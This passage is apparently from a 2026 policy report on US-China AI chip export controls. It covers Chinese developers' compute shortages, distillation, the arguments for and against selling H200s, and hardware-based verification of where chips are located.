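Moonshot ran short of compute as soon as K3 was a success. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so one copy of the model takes up at least ten H200s, not counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Zhipu had a similar problem in January 2026, when it cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level.

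These limits are stronger evidence of a compute shortage than interviews are, because a company loses revenue when it turns away paying customers. They don't prove that export controls caused the shortage, though, because American companies with popular models also run short of compute.

Reports of the most serious delays come from anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The loss would come at a bad time because Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, is supposed to be much larger than K3, and the company was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to train it, according to Chen (2026) in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi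 K4*.

A longer interval between releases widens the gap even if each new model is as good as it would have been. Suppose a model is five months behind on the day of its release. If the developer releases a new model every six months, it is eight months behind on average, because its latest model has been out for an average of three months. With a release every 12 months, it is 11 months behind on average and 17 months behind just before each release. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole, because other developers release models in between. The forecast also assumes a complete cut-off, which the November rule doesn't impose.

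The same article says that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. One source expected the new restrictions on compute to delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also names DeepSeek as a company with stalled models.

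### What makes up for missing chips?

Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that "we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency, as Fortune (2026) reports. DeepSeek's V3 is the best-documented example of what efficiency can do. It uses a design called a mixture of experts, which splits the model into many parts and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token:

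- with the parameters it uses, 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- with all its parameters, 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations

The design cut the arithmetic to an eighteenth of what a conventional model of the same size would need. DeepSeek also did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic and finished in about two months. It put the cost at $5.6 million, a famous and often misread figure. This is the rental price of the chips for the final run, and DeepSeek said it excluded earlier research and experiments.

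This kind of efficiency saves much more arithmetic than memory, because the chips still have to hold every parameter. It also gives Chinese developers no lasting advantage, since DeepSeek publishes its methods and an American developer can use them on ten times as many chips.

Releasing models openly helps Chinese developers reach users even when they lack the compute to serve them. Once Moonshot or Zhipu publishes a model's parameters, cloud companies anywhere can run it on their own chips, including American companies with many Blackwell chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy. Fortune reports that the American company Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its coding agent. This outside use requires none of the Chinese developer's compute, but it brings in little or no revenue,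 doesn't show the developer what users do with the model, and doesn't help train the next one.

Chinese chips and their software can handle some training, at least when Huawei's engineers are closely involved. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it had trained entirely on Ascends.

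DeepSeek had a worse experience. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it had tried to train R1's successor on Ascends, had repeated technical failures and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while keeping Ascends for inference. The failures delayed the model by months. A developer that switches chips has to rewrite and retest much of its software, which takes time from engineers who would otherwise improve the model. Even if every run succeeded, Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace the ones Chinese companies rent abroad and buy from Nvidia.

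The most disputed substitute for compute is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways to use American models' output.

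Distillation mainly reduces the number of experiments a developer has to run. A weaker model can learn how to work through a problem from a stronger model's answers, without long reinforcement learning. But distillation replaces very little of the bulk of training. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, said in February 2026 that the three had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 160 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of the amount of text on which DeepSeek trained V3.

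A distilled model also tends to be weakest where its teacher model provides little to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one reason K3 does poorly at cyber attacks. This is plausible because American models often refuse to write such attacks. Developers can lose access to the teacher model's outputs, too. According to The Business Times, better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic partly caused GLM-5.5's delay.

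### Is compute really the cause?

More compute doesn't reliably buy a better model, as the estimates and index scores from Epoch AI show.

| Model | Version tested | Estimated operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 137 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

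Grok 3 took about 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored two points higher, which is within the margin of error. Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months after GPT-5, scored within five points of it with about a sixteenth of the compute.

Part of this is the advantage of following others. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year. Over three months that saves about a quarter, far less than a factor of 16. Sparse designs, distillation and tuning for well-known tests probably account for much of the rest. The figure for GPT-5 is also speculative. The table is therefore consistent with compute mattering a lot at the frontier, where there is nobody to copy, but it does rule out the idea that a developer with a tenth of the chips makes only a tenth of the progress.

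Money explains less of the gap than the spending figures suggest. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But the leading Chinese developers can raise money. CAISI puts Zhipu's market value at $65 billion in July 2026, on revenue of $105 million the year before. Selling new shares worth 1 per cent of its market value would pay for about 24,000 H200s at Nvidia's price, if Zhipu could get them. The asking price of H200 servers in China has also tripled, which would make little sense if buyers were short only of cash. Money probably still limits small start-ups.

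Access to chips isn't enough on its own either. Mistral, a French developer, can buy whatever Nvidia chips it can afford. Its Medium 3 model scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, and a DeepSeek model released the same month scored 142. DeepSeek had some other advantage over Mistral, and talent is an obvious candidate. The Next Web notes that far fewer AI researchers move to the United States than before. If Chinese developers were short of talent, they would get poor results for the compute they have, but their results have been good for that amount of compute.

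The effect of data is harder to separate from that of compute because the supply of both tightened in November 2026. The remote-access rule can't be the main cause of GLM-5.5's delay, since Zhipu had planned to release the model in the month the rule took effect, and a model of that size takes more than a few weeks to train. Distillation safeguards, a general chip shortage and ordinary engineering problems are all still possible causes.

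Most comparisons use release dates, which can understate the American lead when American developers hold back finished models. If an American company finishes a model in February and releases it in June, a Chinese model that matches it in July is five months behind but appears to be only one month behind. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. In CAISI's assessment, it scored 57 per cent on an exploit-writing test, compared with 38 per cent for the public Opus 4.8 and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. Chinese developers may also hold models back, though a company that needs attention and customers has less reason to wait.

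The deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing foreign data centres to get a licence offers an unusually good test of whether Chinese developers are held back more by limited compute or by safeguards against distillation. Moonshot depends heavily on rented foreign chips, while other developers have more of their own in China, and the safeguards affect them all. If compute is the main limit, Moonshot's releases should slow down much more than those of its better-supplied rivals. A slowdown at all of them together would be better explained by the loss of American training data. The comparison would be stronger if developers published how much compute they used for experiments as well as for final runs, but almost none do.

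A model's weaknesses would also help show whether a shortage of compute or of distillation data held it back. A shortage of compute should hurt most in skills that need long reinforcement learning, such as hard mathematics, whether or not developers can train on American models' answers. A shortage of distillation data should hurt most where American models refuse to answer or don't show their reasoning. Kimi K3 was weak at both hard mathematics and cyber attacks, so its results so far fit either explanation.

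## Should the United States sell advanced AI chips to China?

Evidence from 2026 supports the opponents of H200 sales on most of the disputed facts. An H200 that reaches a Chinese company adds to China's compute, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make. Building new H200s also uses memory and factory capacity that could go into better chips for American buyers. Beijing's import limits have badly weakened the main argument for selling, which is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. The opponents' claims about military benefit are harder to check. People who agree on all this can still disagree about how hard the United States should try to hold China back.

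### The case for denial

People who want to deny China advanced chips see compute as the one part of AI in which the United States has a clear lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He concludes that chip controls are the only American policy that can slow Chinese AI. In his comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, also for the Council, he finds that the American lead in hardware is large and growing, and argues that the United States has no strategic reason to give it away.

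The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, warned that H200s would let Chinese developers build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, at roughly 50 per cent higher cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In January 2026 he compared H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs scarce chips itself, so it would gain commercially from a ban.

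Members of both parties in Congress agree with them. At a hearing that month, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of "ceding our advantage" and using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Republican Michael McCaul said, "You cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China," though BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* notes that he didn't mention the H200 by name.

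David Feith, who worked on technology policy in Trump's National Security Council, made a commercial argument against selling the chips to China in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He told senators that a high market share for Nvidia in China could weaken American companies elsewhere, because Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and build better cloud services, then sell both in other countries.

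### The case for selling

White House officials saw H200 sales as a compromise between selling Blackwell chips and selling nothing, which they thought would help Huawei, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Profit (2025). David Sacks had defended H20 sales similarly in July 2025, saying they would blunt Huawei's efforts to win more of the global market (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025).

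Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip" and that the volume limit restrained sales. "We’re not opening the floodgates," he said. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed the Commerce Department to act against chip diversion, but he still thought the overall policy was right once BIS had restricted remote access. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he said in an interview, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

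Nvidia wants to sell more widely in China, and in 2025 it sought permission to sell a Blackwell chip there. Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market to grow in. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Huang largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling weaker chips to China discourages it from developing its own and keeps it dependent on the United States.

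Some analysts with less at stake support parts of this case. Brookings argued in August 2025 that selling chips to China could help preserve American leadership. Like McGuire, ITIF supports controls on chipmaking equipment, so the two sides disagree mainly about finished chips.

### Containment and the fear of a race

The Chinese government opposes the controls, and Chinese analysts describe them as an attempt to stop China's technological progress. The Commerce Ministry said that the November 2026 controls undermined market rules and disrupted chip supply chains. In the state-run Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Huo Jianguo, a former head of a trade research academy, says of the controls that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses."

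This criticism doesn't mean China wants unlimited American chips. Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of China's semiconductor industry association, told Chinese companies to be cautious about ordering H200s and questioned Washington's "true strategic intent". Beijing's import limits weaken its complaint that Washington is disrupting the market, although a government can reasonably object to foreign controls while protecting its own industry.

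Other critics object to the idea of a race. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) cites two law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, who reject the logic of a race to a finish line in AI capabilities. In January 2025, the technology executive Alvin Graylin and the analyst Paul Triolo argued in MIT Technology Review that neither country could win an AI arms race and both should cooperate. They worry that a government that believes its rival is trying to cripple it will push its developers to move faster, accept more risk and share less about safety.

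The usual reply is that a longer lead gives American developers time to test their models before release, but this helps only if they use the time for testing, and American companies also race each other. Controls do cause friction between the governments. Feith says the administration shelved a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened retaliation. According to Caputo and Curi, Lutnick warned in November that acting against companies suspected of diverting chips "will start a trade war with China", while other officials replied that China was already doing what he feared. None of this shows whether the friction has made AI developers less careful. Opposing a race is also not necessarily a reason to favour sales, since more chips would let Chinese developers race faster too.

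### Does a sale add to China's compute?

McGuire's best-known projection assumes that Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Under that assumption, China would acquire more compute in 2026 than its own factories could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The table converts the think tank's aggressive forecast for Huawei into H200-equivalents.

| Source of chips | Number of chips | H200-equivalents |
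|---|---|---|
| H200 imports, 2026 | 3 million | 3.0 million |
| Huawei, 2026 | 1 million 910Cs and 1 million 950s | 1.3 million |
| Huawei, 2027 | 4 million 950s | 2.0 million |

Imports and domestic chips would total 4.3 million H200-equivalents in 2026, more than twice Huawei's output in 2027. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the imports equally, each would get 750,000 H200s, nearly three times the compute of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the largest data centre operating when McGuire wrote.

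Sales fell far short of the projected three million. The rule that BIS published a month later limited exports of each chip to half of what its maker had shipped to American users. The Institute for Progress put the limit for the H200 at about 790,000, assuming that Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million and that three quarters of them went to the United States. CNAS (2026) put the limit at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents with AMD's chips included. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 were equal to about 89,000 H200s, 3 per cent of the projected number.

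Some opponents also underestimated how much China could make. In March 2026 the Institute for Progress said that a million exported chips would give Chinese developers about four times as much compute as China could manufacture that year. This implies domestic output of roughly 250,000 H200-equivalents, but Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000. A million H200s would still be a very large addition, but closer to one year of Chinese production than to four.

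Most of the computing power China gained from US chips would add to its total, at least at first. In July 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) argued that blocking Nvidia's H20 would not simply shift demand to Chinese chips, because Chinese companies couldn't make enough. They still couldn't in 2026, when Huawei had more orders than it could fill and a memory shortage limited its output. If Alibaba buys an Nvidia H200 instead of a Huawei Ascend under these conditions, another customer buys the Ascend, and Huawei makes as many chips as before.

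A licensed H200 adds less to China's computing power if it replaces a smuggled chip or one rented abroad, because the buyer mainly saves money. The November rule makes large rentals harder, so future H200 sales would replace fewer rentals.

The answer would change if Huawei had unsold chips, because H200 imports could then take its customers and cause it to cut production. Epoch AI expects memory to stop being Huawei's main constraint by about 2028, so the displacement argument could become much stronger within a few years. Huawei's Ascend 960, with roughly the H200's processing performance, will also make the H200 less valuable to buyers who can get a 960. Huawei has moved the planned release of the training version from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first quarter.

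### Does a sale take chips from American buyers?

The most detailed estimate of this cost comes from the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It finds that each exported H200 can cost American customers 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gains. The calculation starts with high-bandwidth memory. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3E, and Nvidia's better B200 uses eight stacks of the same type. The memory in one H200 could therefore supply three quarters of a B200:

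- American loss: 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion 8-bit operations per second
- Chinese gain: 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second
- ratio: 3,375 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

Making 100,000 H200s for China could thus delay 75,000 B200s.

The two chips also compete for factory capacity, because TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. The chips need different types of CoWoS packaging, but the two types share some equipment. The Institute for Progress found that memory, wafers and packaging were all in short supply in 2026. The main memory makers had sold out for the year, and TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times its capacity.

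The think tank acknowledges that the ratio of 1.7 is a maximum. The ratio would be that high only if memory makers couldn't increase supply at all and every diverted stack would otherwise have gone into a B200 for an American customer. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. If American customers would otherwise have received that share of the B200s, their loss would be about 1.3 times China's gain.

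The ratio also depends on which input is scarcest and which chip Nvidia would make instead. The first row of the table is the think tank's estimate, and the other rows apply the same method to different cases. Like the estimate of 1.7, they assume that the lost chips would all have gone to Americans.

| What limits production | Chips lost per H200 | American compute lost per unit China gains |
|---|---|---|
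| Memory stacks that the H200 and B200 share | 0.75 B200 | 1.7 |
| Layers of memory, if Nvidia would make B300s | 0.5 B300 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Silicon for processors | 0.5 B200 | 1.1 |
| Nothing, because the H200s are surplus stock | none | 0 |

The B300's memory stacks have 12 layers and the H200's have eight, so Nvidia can't use finished stacks meant for one chip in the other. Memory makers would have to change what they produce, which takes longer. The third row reflects the size of the chips. A B200 contains two large processors, while an H200 contains one.

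Selling old stock is very different from making new chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. But the chips were still useful, as the average price of renting an H200 in the cloud rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. Some American buyers might have wanted them at the $27,000 offered to China, which was below online prices of $30,000 to $34,000. Others could reportedly already get them for less than $20,000. Determining how many American buyers wanted the stock would require Nvidia's private order and price data.

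Nvidia then made about 250,000 more H200s in early 2026, when memory and factory capacity were scarce. The think tank estimates that those chips used enough memory for at most about 188,000 B200s. In March, while it waited for Beijing's approval, Nvidia reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its next-generation Rubin chips. This suggests that the same capacity could serve American customers.

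The evidence therefore points to a real drawback to producing new chips for China, but only a weak case against selling old stock. The roughly 89,000 chips that Nvidia sold to China by October could all have come from the stock it held in 2025. More memory and packaging capacity would reduce the drawback of new production, as would a fall in American demand. TechInsights also says that in a tight market, extra Chinese demand could let Nvidia charge all its customers more.

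An extra 100,000 H200s would add about 10 per cent to the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Even at the maximum ratio, the United States would lose only about 1 per cent of its stock. Anyone worried mainly about the gap between the two countries should therefore care more about China's gain than America's loss.

### Does selling keep China dependent on Nvidia's software?

Each new Nvidia cluster gives Chinese engineers a reason to keep writing code for Nvidia's CUDA software, and leaves Huawei with fewer users to help improve its own software. This is the most plausible part of Nvidia's argument, but it holds only if Chinese companies can buy enough chips and trust that they will still be able to buy them in a few years.

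Beijing's import limits quickly undermined the first condition. Four days after Trump announced the H200 decision, Sacks said, "They’re rejecting our chips," and was no longer certain that the strategy would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In *Can NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China’s AI Chip Self-sufficiency Plan?* (2025), Counterpoint Research expected Nvidia to recover perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of the Chinese market, depending on what Beijing allowed. The firm also thought that access to the H200 would give Chinese chipmakers a clear target and motivate them.

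Washington undermined the second condition when it stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025. *Ball game's over* argues that Chinese officials no longer regard American chip companies as reliable suppliers. It compares the H200 with Visa and Mastercard, which China kept out of its domestic market while its own network, UnionPay, caught up. Beijing agreed to open the market after losing a trade case in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. Chinese merchants had to accept worse service for years, and AI developers may have to do the same with chips.

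Some opponents think the strategy would fail even if Beijing bought freely. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, called the idea of making China "addicted" to American technology a myth in testimony published by the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations writes of Beijing, "It buys today to learn today, with the intention to build tomorrow." *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, also argues that China buys American chips while it strengthens its own industry.

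McGuire instead called Beijing's refusal to buy the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, but Beijing restricted that too. Beijing could still be holding out for Blackwell, but a policy of building up domestic suppliers explains both refusals more simply.

Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia for training. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times that existing H20s and H200s could support companies' current operations for another six to 12 months, but that expanding clusters to train the next flagship models would be harder. Inference is easier to move off Nvidia chips. In June 2026, Huawei and a unit of China Mobile tested an inference system for long inputs on a live telecom network. Processing long inputs needs fast memory, where the H200 has an advantage.

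On the evidence of 2026, Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia for training mainly because the alternatives are poor, and licensed sales have done little to preserve that dependence. Nvidia sold too few H200s to keep most developers on its software, and Beijing wants inference to move to Chinese chips anyway. The RTX PRO 5500 will be a better test of whether sales preserve dependence, because it also runs CUDA and the largest Chinese companies want it for inference. If Beijing lets in the roughly 700,000 cards that buyers expect by the end of 2027, and developers then put off moving their software to Chinese chips, Nvidia's argument will look much stronger.

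Even if Chinese buyers came to depend on American chips, the US government would have difficulty using that dependence as leverage. It could threaten to cut off supply, but each threat would give buyers more reason to switch suppliers. If it promised never to cut them off, Nvidia would keep its customers, but the government would lose most of its leverage.

### How would sales help China's military?

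The best evidence is about what military-linked institutions try to buy. Tech Policy Press mentions a report that found hundreds of cases in which Chinese military entities sought advanced Nvidia chips. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities with close links to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, bought servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Both were already on the US Entity List. This evidence shows demand and some purchases, but much less about what the buyers did with the chips.

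The amounts in public records can be tiny. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does extensive defence research, sought two H200 cards. Two cards can analyse images or run a medium-sized model, but they can't train a frontier model. Limiting large commercial sales would do little to stop purchases this small.

Officials disagree about what China's military could do without American chips. At a House hearing, the Democrat Bill Foster raised nuclear weapons design and military logistics. Kratsios replied, "The Chinese already have access to chips that can work on all these." Huang said in July 2025 that China's military would avoid depending on American chips because Washington could cut them off. The procurement records show that some military institutions want Nvidia chips, but they are consistent with the armed forces avoiding reliance on them for important systems.

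The larger military argument is an inference from China's general progress in AI. More compute would help Chinese companies train better models, and the armed forces could use those models for cyber attacks, intelligence or planning. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so the military can download them without buying a restricted chip. The licence condition against military use can't prevent that. However, the military could also download American models whose parameters are public, so not all of its gains would come from chip sales.

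Michael Horowitz, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that military competition in AI could peak much sooner than commercial competition, which may last for decades. Many American military leaders believe that Xi Jinping wants the ability to invade Taiwan by 2027, though it is unclear whether he intends to invade. A temporary increase in China's compute could therefore matter even if Huawei would eventually have supplied the same amount.

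The evidence supports concern about military use, but it doesn't show how much a given number of H200s would add to China's military power. Documents showing that China's armed forces rely on large Nvidia clusters, or on models that companies trained with licensed H200s, would greatly strengthen the case for blocking sales. Evidence that the armed forces can do the same work equally well on Huawei's chips would weaken it. Secret intelligence may already include evidence of either kind, but the public debate can't draw on it.

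### What does Nvidia lose, and does it spend less on research?

Nvidia got 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue from China before the controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Huang has said the company once held about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced AI chips, and has estimated that the market could be worth $50 billion a year. Asianet Newsable reports that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the figure for the H200 alone at $10 billion a year if China accepted the chips.

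These large sums matter much less to Nvidia than they did, because the company has grown so fast. At the rate of the quarter to October 2026, its revenue is about $460 billion a year. The $10 billion estimate is about 2 per cent of that, and Huang's $50 billion is about 11 per cent. Nvidia can also sell much of what China doesn't buy to other customers, so it loses less revenue than the value of the missed Chinese sales. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next quarterly forecast.

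The lost sales do not appear to have reduced Nvidia's research. In the nine months to October 2025, when the H20 restrictions cost it billions of dollars, its research and development spending rose by about 40 per cent from a year earlier to $13 billion. Over the same period it returned $37 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, money it could have spent on more research if it had considered that worthwhile.

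The loss could matter more over a longer period. If American companies cut their spending on data centres, Nvidia would have spare capacity and Chinese orders would become valuable again. By then, Huawei might have used its protected home market to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's in other countries. Huawei's AI chip revenue is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, but its Ascend chips become more useful to all customers as Chinese developers write software for them.

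Nvidia's revenue is an argument for selling chips to China, and American supply is an argument against it. While chips are scarce, Nvidia loses little by staying out of China, and making more H200s leaves fewer chips for American buyers. If chips became plentiful, exports would barely reduce the supply for American buyers, but losing China would hurt Nvidia much more. Chips were scarce in late 2026, so both considerations favoured denying China the chips.

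## What can governments regulate through their control of chips?

A government that controls chips can decide who trains large AI models and on what conditions. It has much less control over what the chips compute after delivery. The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports, and Congress may soon require checks on where exported chips are. An agreement with China to limit frontier AI would also need checks on what the chips are doing, but engineers have only designed most of those checks or tested them on a small scale.

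### Why regulate chips?

Chips are easier to control than model parameters or training methods because they are physical objects. People can copy parameters, and training methods spread through papers and when people change jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of power. Governments can also block chip sales, and engineers can count the operations that chips perform.

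Few companies can make advanced chips, their memory or the machines that print them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this concentration would make it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Developers also need many chips, since a single H200 would take about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Regulation could therefore still work if a regulator lost track of a few.

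This control is getting weaker. If better algorithms cut the compute a model needs by two thirds a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a training run that takes 10,000 H200s one month would take about 370 H200s the same time three years later. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites with slow links between them, which makes a large run harder to notice.

New rules also do little about chips that are already in use. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace all but about a million of the rest. And the United States can't stop Huawei from selling its own chips to a Chinese buyer.

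Some proposals would require new security circuits in every chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough data centres would have them four years after that. Chipmaking may be less concentrated by then.

### Licences with conditions

BIS can set conditions that apply after a chip is delivered. Under one existing programme, approved foreign data centres must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the log with those on the chips in the racks.

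Inspectors can be deceived, though. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in secret key.

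They also describe a cheaper method that nobody uses yet for export controls. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have to send those chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A small sample is enough to reveal a large diversion. If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips are missing, the chance that 60 random requests include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

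The same 60 requests work almost as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. Data centres already remove faulty chips, so the extra disruption would be modest.

BIS would need more staff for all of this. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, nearly twice its 2026 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would be too little. They favour private auditors accredited by BIS.

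### Reports from cloud providers

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they use. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 50,000 H200s running 8-bit operations would reach that capacity. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires suppliers to check for Chinese users but doesn't create a general reporting system.

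In tests cited by Ansari, software distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false if large training runs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are large runs and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 large runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false.

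The tests also assumed that customers weren't trying to deceive the software. A customer could make training look like something else, or split it between cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run.

### Location verification

A chip's location can be checked by measuring how quickly it answers a message. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the method:

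1. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable challenge.
2. The chip answers with the help of its secret key, which proves its identity.
3. The server measures the delay and converts it into a distance.
4. Several servers combine their estimates to narrow down the location.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

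maximum distance ≈ 100 km × delay in milliseconds

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than about 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the response but can't make the signal travel faster through the fibre. The check therefore works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but much less well for finding a missing one.

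In practice, cable detours and router delays make the location estimate less exact. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites the research centre CSET as putting the error at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Hong Kong reliably from neighbouring Shenzhen. A landmark close to the data centre would make the estimate more precise, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

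Smugglers could attack the system in several ways. If the server is set up for ordinary internet delays, a fast private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is. An attacker could also take over a landmark server, or extract a chip's secret key and use it to respond from another machine. A chip in a warehouse can't respond, so the check doesn't cover shipping. Still, the check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run the servers.

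Engineers have built a basic version of location tracking for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia now has its own. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software tracks chips' locations by combining data from the servers with measurements of delay. It covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). This is a small share of the world's total. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

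### The Chip Security Act

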